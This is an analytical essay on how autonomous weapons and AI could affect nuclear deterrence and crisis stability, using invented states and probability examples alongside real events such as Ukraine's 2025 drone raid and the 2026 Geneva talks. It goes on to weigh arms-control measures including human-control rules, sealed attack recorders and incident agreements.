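Suppose Borea has 12 mobile launchers and Arland attacks them all at once. (All figures for these imaginary states are invented.) If Arland has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying all 12 is 0.9^12, or 28%.

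| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 12 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 28% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.1 |

Even 90% is hard to reach, because Arland has to find each launcher and then hit it. If it succeeds 95% of the time at each step, it destroys about 90% of the launchers.

Launchers also move. One driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 2 km of its last known position after 3 minutes, an area of about 13 square kilometres. After 15 minutes the area is about 314 square kilometres. Roads and hills make the real area smaller, but it still grows much faster than the delay. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to track every launcher at the same time, send the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved on.

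Cheap decoys make it even harder to destroy every launcher. If Arland has 24 missiles, each with a 70% chance of destroying its target, it can fire two at each of Borea's 12 launchers and has a 32% chance of destroying them all. If Borea adds 12 convincing decoys, Arland can fire only one missile at each target, and its chance of destroying all the launchers falls to about 1%.

The errors may not be independent, however. Thick cloud or a corrupted data feed could hide every launcher at once. In the extreme case, Arland would have a 90% chance of destroying all 12 launchers, compared with 28% if the errors were independent, and a 10% chance of destroying none, which would leave it facing Borea's whole force. Arland could not find out beforehand whether its errors were independent because, as Winter-Levy notes, a state cannot rehearse a disarming strike against real submarines or command networks.

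This uncertainty deters Arland, which has to be almost sure of success, but it also frightens Borea. Suppose Borea thinks Arland probably has an 80% chance of destroying each launcher, but sees a one-in-ten chance that secret advances have raised this to 99%. Borea's estimate of the chance of losing all its launchers then rises from 7% to 15%, even if the advances do not exist. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought automation was more likely to make rivals believe that disarming strikes had become easier than to actually make them easier. A frightened Borea might plan to launch as soon as it received a warning, or let local commanders launch without orders. Either step would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

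### Doubts about finding submarines and launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar hardly works underwater, only low-frequency sound travels far, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine would probably gain nothing.

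Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI that helps interpret passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offered a real but gradual improvement in detection. He concludes that none of these technologies is a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. That conclusion does not cover submarines that are already vulnerable. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, though it could never have destroyed them all.

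Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans*, by contrast, warn that the task of keeping missile submarines hidden may become "insuperable". Sanchez's conclusion covers only the near term, so both could be right. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that a navy can also use the same sensors and uncrewed vehicles to protect its submarines from anything following them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, likewise find that new technologies could expose nuclear forces to constant surveillance but could also give them better ways to deceive an enemy.

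Experts disagree more about mobile launchers. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, as summarised in War on the Rocks, think too few pictures of launchers exist to train software that can tell them from commercial trucks. Winter-Levy thinks states probably have plenty of pictures, since China drives its launchers through Beijing in parades. But parade pictures may not help software much in recognising a launcher under netting in a forest. Lalwani adds that a defender can cover roads with nets, move launchers at night or under cloud, and hide them in tunnels, none of which requires advanced AI.

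These reassurances assume that the defender has time to respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could endanger deterrence by the mid-2030s, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very sudden advance might do so. That possibility deserves more weight now that leading technologists have warned they may be close to automating AI research. But even if software improved overnight, filling an ocean with sensors would take years, and a rival would probably notice.

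### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from wooden cabins on trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of which was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The operation, called Spiderweb, took 18 months to plan. The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

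Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared videos with satellite images and counted 12 destroyed, 2 damaged and 8 possibly damaged. The destroyed aircraft were seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and a cargo plane. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) gives the same total. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says* (2025), US officials estimated that about ten were destroyed, while Russia said the aircraft were only damaged and that it would restore them. The satellite images make the Russian account hard to believe.

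Operators outside Russia flew the drones through Russian mobile phone networks. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically when they reached "a specifically designated target". CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone used AI to attack autonomously. But CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, written within days of the raid, says the drones located and struck targets independently. The security service's statement fits the more cautious account better, because it describes a route and a target that people had chosen. The raid was therefore mostly remotely controlled, with something like last-mile autonomy as a backup. Fully autonomous drones would not have needed the phone network, which Russia could have switched off if it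 had known about the plan.

The bombers were easy targets partly because only four Russian airfields could house heavy bombers permanently (Starchak, 2025, *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*). Russian officers had talked about building shelters since 2022, but the bombers still stood in the open, in part because planners assumed that fear of a nuclear response would deter an attack.

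Russia's public reaction was mild. Its deputy foreign minister urged the United States and Britain to help stop further escalation, and President Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond. Russia showed no public sign of changing its nuclear posture, but it did move its aircraft. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that most Tu-95s are now at Ukrainka, a base in the far east, and that the newer Tu-160s are scattered.

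### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on important military infrastructure if its loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". CSIS thinks the raid met this condition, but that is doubtful because the raid hardly affected Russia's ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,800 strategic warheads deployed, of which only about 200 are at bomber bases. The rest are on land-based missiles and submarines. The doctrine also allows a nuclear response to a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border, but these drones took off inside Russia.

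Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council argues that the raid shows analysts exaggerate the risk that conventional attacks on nuclear forces will lead to nuclear war. He makes an exception for attacks that threaten a large part of an arsenal. Starchak offers a narrower explanation, that the bombers had in practice become conventional weapons and legitimate targets because Russia had used them for years to fire conventional missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine.

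Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bombers is good evidence that destroying a few nuclear-capable aircraft does not automatically bring nuclear retaliation. It is much weaker evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that the raid was the start of a nuclear first strike. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether an attack on their missile silos would follow.

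A few peaceful outcomes also cannot rule out a serious risk. If each attack of this kind had a 10% chance of provoking a nuclear response, there would be a 59% chance that five attacks provoked none. A case between two nuclear powers would be more informative. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in this way during its 2025 fighting with Pakistan, but it does not name the site or the weapon.

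### Weapons and radars with two jobs

Bombers are not the only equipment used for both nuclear and conventional war. Kristensen and colleagues say that nearly every launcher for Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons can also fire conventional ones. Two bases for one of these systems, the Iskander missile, were damaged in early 2025, probably by Ukrainian drones. Software that recognises an Iskander launcher by its shape cannot identify the kind of warhead it carries, although Russia normally seems to store these nuclear warheads separately.

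Shared radars and command links may be more dangerous to attack, because their loss could leave a government unable to tell whether a nuclear strike is coming. Horowitz warns that systems which mix nuclear and conventional command could put nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional war. Suppose Borea uses one radar both to direct its air defences and to watch for nuclear missiles, and Arland's autonomous drones destroy it while attacking air-defence radars. Before the attack, Borea thought there was a 1% chance that Arland was preparing a nuclear strike. Arland would certainly destroy the radar before such a strike, but Borea thinks there is also a 20% chance that it would do so in a conventional war. The loss of the radar should therefore raise Borea's estimate to about 5%, while leaving Borea with less information to check that estimate.

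This would be inadvertent escalation. Arland could program its drones to avoid certain radars, but Borea would first have to reveal which ones mattered, and it might then hide valuable conventional equipment beside them.

Russia reacted more sharply to Ukrainian strikes on its early-warning radars in May 2024 than to the bomber raid a year later. CSIS reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister blamed Western support for the radar strikes and warned that the response could be "asymmetrical". The stronger reaction is consistent with the idea that radars are more sensitive targets than bombers, but Russia may have been reacting to the Western support it thought Ukraine had received.

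A state may still be able to retaliate after its command links are destroyed. For example, British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. An attacker therefore has good reason to leave command links alone, but a state whose links are hit by accident may believe the attack was deliberate.

### Confidence and dangerous automation

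A government that fears for its nuclear forces may give machines more control over them. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could make escalation happen at machine speed. He and his co-authors had suggested the same link in 2019.

The argument depends on how much automation would improve a state's chance of being able to retaliate after an attack. Suppose a confident state puts that chance at 95%, and automatic launch would raise it to 98%. A fearful state puts its chance at 40%, and automatic launch would raise it to 90%. If the system is equally likely to launch by mistake in both countries, the confident state would be running that risk for a gain of 3 percentage points and the fearful state for a gain of 50. Under automatic launch, there might be no officer like Petrov to question a false warning.

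The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, it would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the general staff. If nobody answered, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

Horowitz's current examples are the United States, which chose to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber, and Russia, which is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted to automate.

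Russia seems an awkward example, since it has hundreds of warheads on submarines. Horowitz attributes its interest to its weakness in conventional forces, which is not quite the same as doubt about its second strike. Kristensen and colleagues explain it better by pointing out that Russian leaders have long believed American missile defences could one day undermine their ability to retaliate. If they are right, Russia fits the thesis because its leaders lack confidence in their second strike, even though outsiders think Russia's forces are secure. Poseidon was tested in October 2025, but as of March 2026 analysts did not believe it was operational.

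There is little direct evidence for the thesis. Horowitz himself says that the use of AI in nuclear forces is at too early a stage to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability. Among his examples, Russia and North Korea are autocracies, so their rulers' distrust of their own officers could also explain an interest in machines. A good test would be a democracy that began to doubt its second-strike capability, or an autocracy that became more confident in its own.

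If Horowitz is right, conventional autonomous weapons could make nuclear war more likely even if they never find a submarine. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a state could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an enemy could reliably locate its submarines. A convincing rumour that an enemy could do this might have some of the same effect. Conversely, a state that believes Sanchez's findings has less reason to automate.

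### Three nuclear rivals

Suppose Arland has 100 warheads and expects 30 to survive an attack by Borea. It believes that 20 are enough to deter any one rival, so its force is large enough while Borea is its only rival. Cresta then builds a nuclear force too. Before a war, the same 20 warheads can threaten both rivals, since Arland does not have to choose a target in advance. But if Borea attacks and Arland fires 20 warheads in return, Arland has 10 left, too few to deter Cresta. To keep 20 in reserve, Arland needs 40 to survive, which means starting with about 134 at the same survival rate.

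A joint attack would be worse. If each rival's strike leaves 30% of its targets intact, only 9 of Arland's 100 warheads survive both. Arland would need about 220 to be left with 20. But Borea and Cresta would each see Arland's arsenal grow, and each would have to consider that all of it might be used against it.

Massa expects China's arsenal to nearly match the American one in size by the mid-2030s. The United States deters nuclear war partly by threatening to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons, so each new Chinese launcher is another target and adds to the pressure for more American warheads. The Arms Control Association says that the United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they believe they have.

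They are doing so with fewer agreed limits, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The United States rejected a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, although Russia has said it will keep to them for now. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60% by loading more onto its existing missiles and bombers. It could arm the bombers within days, but adding warheads to all the land-based missiles could take years. The Irregular Warfare Center says the three powers are also competing to bring AI into their nuclear systems.

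American planners cannot be sure whether Russia and China would act together. The two countries flew their tenth joint bomber patrol in December 2025, but Russia also seems to keep shorter-range nuclear weapons partly to offset China's growing conventional forces. Each of the three countries therefore has some reason to worry about the other two.

Massa suggests that advanced conventional weapons, perhaps including drones, could cover some of the targets that would otherwise require more American warheads. This might slow the growth of the American arsenal. But the same weapons could make China and Russia doubt their ability to launch a second strike, and a surveillance network designed to find Chinese launchers might also help to find Russian ones.

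Hidden submarines are a safer way to keep enough warheads to deter both rivals. If Arland kept 40 of its 100 warheads on submarines that nobody could find, it would still have 20 for each rival after a joint attack, without building any more.

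## Whether rivals can agree on limits

Arland can hide its nuclear submarines on its own, but it needs Borea's cooperation to keep the two countries' patrol boats from firing on each other by mistake. Governments and researchers have proposed agreements ranging from a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons to a phone line between two capitals. These proposals address different dangers, and compliance with the most ambitious ones tends to be the hardest to check.

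### What each measure could prevent

| Measure | Danger it addresses | What it leaves | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Accidental clashes, pressure to remove people from decisions | Surprise attacks by remotely controlled swarms | Hardly, before the weapons fight |
| A person approves each attack | The same, if the person has time to think | The same | Hardly |
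| Nuclear forces off limits | Fear of losing the ability to retaliate | Attacks on everything else | Only after an attack |
| Rules for encounters between patrols | Accidental clashes | Deliberate attacks | Mostly, by radar and camera |
| Hotlines | Retaliation after a clash, blaming the wrong state | The clash itself | Only by calling |

Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban on the deployment and use of autonomous weapons. It would prohibit a military practice rather than the underlying technology, much of which self-driving cars also need. They cite the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which allows every other use of lasers. That precedent is encouraging but not very close, because armies could give up blinding lasers without expecting to lose battles.

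Requiring human control is a little weaker than a ban. Arland could keep boats that can fire by themselves, provided an officer approved each attack. In the Dutch simulation, this rule made arms races about a quarter less common. But neither a ban nor a human-control rule would stop a government from using remotely controlled drones to fight a war with little risk to its own soldiers.

Altmann and Sauer also consider a narrower deal in which the leading powers limit encounters between swarms and rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubt that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability. That seems too pessimistic about nuclear targets, because a state that does not expect to disarm its rival gives up little by promising not to try.

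In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. The lists cover places such as reactors and fuel plants, which are hard to hide anyway. A similar list of mobile missile launchers would let an enemy target them, so a state would have to choose between hiding its launchers and placing them under the agreement's protection.

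### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Cold War treaties mostly limited things that satellites and inspectors could count, such as missile silos and bombers. An inspector on Arland's dock can count twenty boats but cannot see whether they are set to fire without human approval. Altmann and Sauer point out that this may depend on a single checkbox on a screen. No state would let a rival read the software that runs its weapons, and even if one did, it could change the setting back within minutes of the inspection.

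Some outward signs can suggest that weapons are attacking without human approval. A drone with no antenna cannot be waiting for an operator's approval, and a navy that attacks with 200 boats at once but has only five operators is probably not approving each shot. But a drone can have an antenna that no one uses, and a navy can train extra operators just to show inspectors. Inspectors can much more easily check the number, range and location of a state's boats.

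### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspection beforehand is so difficult, Altmann and Sauer propose checking afterwards. Their scheme would work roughly as follows.

1. A treaty requires meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the critical functions of a weapon.
2. Each member installs a recorder, or "glass box", in every relevant weapon. It stores all the sensor and control data that pass between the weapon and the people operating or supervising it.
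3. When another member suspects that a weapon attacked on its own, the owner has to produce the records for that attack.
4. The owner gives them in encrypted form to an international monitoring organisation, which investigates whether a person was in control.

Suppose one of Arland's boats fires at 06:14:07. The record might show that the boat sent a picture to shore at 06:13:50 and received approval at 06:14:05. If it shows no approval, Arland has broken the treaty. If the approval came half a second after the picture, someone may have approved the shot without looking, and the treaty would have to specify whether that counts as control.

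The scheme has several weaknesses. The recorder may sink with the boat, or the owner may say that it did. A program could send the approvals, and the record would look the same as if an officer had sent them. Altmann and Sauer suggest that tamper-resistant databases such as blockchains might help, but these can only show that nobody changed a record after storing it, not that it was true to begin with. The investigators must also be able to read the data eventually, which would reveal how well the boat's sensors work.

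Imperfect records can still discourage cheating. Suppose Arland gains 10 if it secretly lets its boats fire on their own and isn't caught, and loses 40 if the monitors catch it (the numbers are invented). Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If there is a 50% chance that someone demands the records, a 40% chance that they survive and a 60% chance that they prove the violation, Arland gets caught 12% of the time, so cheating is worthwhile. If having every boat also send a sealed copy ashore each minute raises the survival rate to 80%, the chance of getting caught rises to 24% and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

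None of this would have prevented the fight in the strait, which was over in a minute. But the records might have helped afterwards, because Arland could have shown Borea that its software mistook sunlight for a missile. In Leys's scenario about the destroyed American aircraft and Chinese air-defence system, the two governments blame each other partly because no such records survive. Glass boxes may therefore be more useful for proving that an incident was an accident than for detecting cheating.

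### Rules for machines that meet at sea

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It would give rivals a forum to share information about their use of military systems based on machine learning, without requiring anyone to give up a weapon. He thinks it could make accidents less likely to escalate.

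The American and Soviet navies had been harassing each other for years before they signed an agreement in 1972. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other and use agreed signals, and it banned them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies passed complaints through their attachés and met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or set a minimum distance between ships.

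By most accounts, the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked well. Dangerous incidents became less common, and in 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones described the agreement as a quiet success for arms control. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean without fighting. Relations were improving in 1972, which may explain part of the change, but the agreement also lasted through the early 1980s, when relations were much worse.

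It did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there. The regular talks on maritime safety that the United States and China set up in 1998 have had a similar problem. They did not prevent the fatal collision of 2001, and China called them off in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024.

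Some of the 1972 rules would suit autonomous boats. If Arland and Borea kept their patrols 6 km apart, a missile travelling at 300 metres a second would take 20 seconds to cross the gap, giving an officer some time to look at a supposed launch before the boats had to respond. Each side could also check the distance by radar without knowing anything about the other's software.

The ban on simulated attacks would be harder to adapt. A sailor knows a gun pointing at the ship is a threat, but Borea cannot know which movements Arland's software will classify as an attack. Arland could publish a list, but Borea could use it to provoke Arland's boats or slip past them. The annual meetings might work better in one respect than they did for crewed ships, because a navy that admits a fault can correct its whole fleet with one software update.

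### Whether more powers make agreement harder

If each party to an agreement complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others, two parties both comply in 81% of cases and five all comply in 59%. An agreement among more powers is also harder to reach, because more governments must accept it. If each of 128 states independently has a 1% chance of rejecting a text, and a single rejection blocks it, the text has about a 28% chance of passing.

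The first calculation assumes that one cheat ruins the agreement. If five states can tolerate one cheat, the agreement holds in 92% of cases, more often than an agreement between two states that must both comply. The states' choices are also not fully independent, since Arland may comply because Borea does, or cheat because it sees Cresta cheating.

Limits can also start among a few states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and more than a hundred other countries joined later. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers for over a decade, until Japan withdrew. Rules for encounters can involve even fewer states, because Arland and Borea can agree on a distance between their patrols without consulting states whose boats never enter those waters.

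Treaties with many members have held too. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and by 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant and watch workers destroy a shell, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a state has given up a software setting that makes a weapon autonomous.

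States can abandon an arms treaty when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. A small group of states that limited its autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure. The number of parties therefore seems less important than whether they include all the states that threaten one another.

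### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether the accord would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to start full negotiations on binding rules.

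Most members of the conference supported legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters during the conference. But *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

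China was more favourable to a new protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists it among the states that supported one or were willing to accept one. China may give up little by doing so, since its own definition of an unacceptable weapon leaves out anything a person can switch off. The same article says that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate stalling but thought the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

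The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be seen less positively. Both reactions are reasonable, because the members have agreed to work on an accord and set a date for it, but any of them can still block the text in 2028.

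Even if the members agree on a text, it might do little for crisis stability. They plan an instrument under international humanitarian law, which protects people once fighting has begun and is not meant to keep two navies that fear each other from starting a war. Altmann and Sauer made a similar objection in 2017 to a voluntary code of conduct based on that law. The description of autonomous weapons that negotiators agreed on in September also mentions loss of life, so a treaty might not cover uncrewed boats that sink only other uncrewed boats. A general requirement of human control would help with both problems, whatever its legal purpose.

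### Pledges and hotlines

Voluntary pledges have been easier to obtain. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to test their systems, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Russia and China have not endorsed it, so it does not commit both sides in the rivalries most likely to produce a dangerous crisis.

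In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government wanted to give a machine that decision, so both gave up little by agreeing. The agreement does not cover warning software that might mislead the person who decides, or autonomous drones that might destroy a radar and make a nuclear attack seem imminent.

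Later talks went beyond nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

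*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer approves every shot, or only that someone switched the weapon on earlier that day. Bessent spoke on 20 November, while American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting a binding treaty. The United States may prefer a promise it can interpret for itself.

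In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the September measures to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. She argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they do not change the balance of power and nobody will verify or enforce them. The measures' modest aims probably made agreement easier, since neither the United States nor China had to trust the other with anything important.

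A hotline is useful only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In the strait, no call could have stopped the fight, but one might stop Borea from retaliating an hour later. Arland's officer would need to know by then why the boats had fired. If the officer can say only that the navy is still investigating, Borea may find it hard to tell whether Arland is hiding a deliberate attack.
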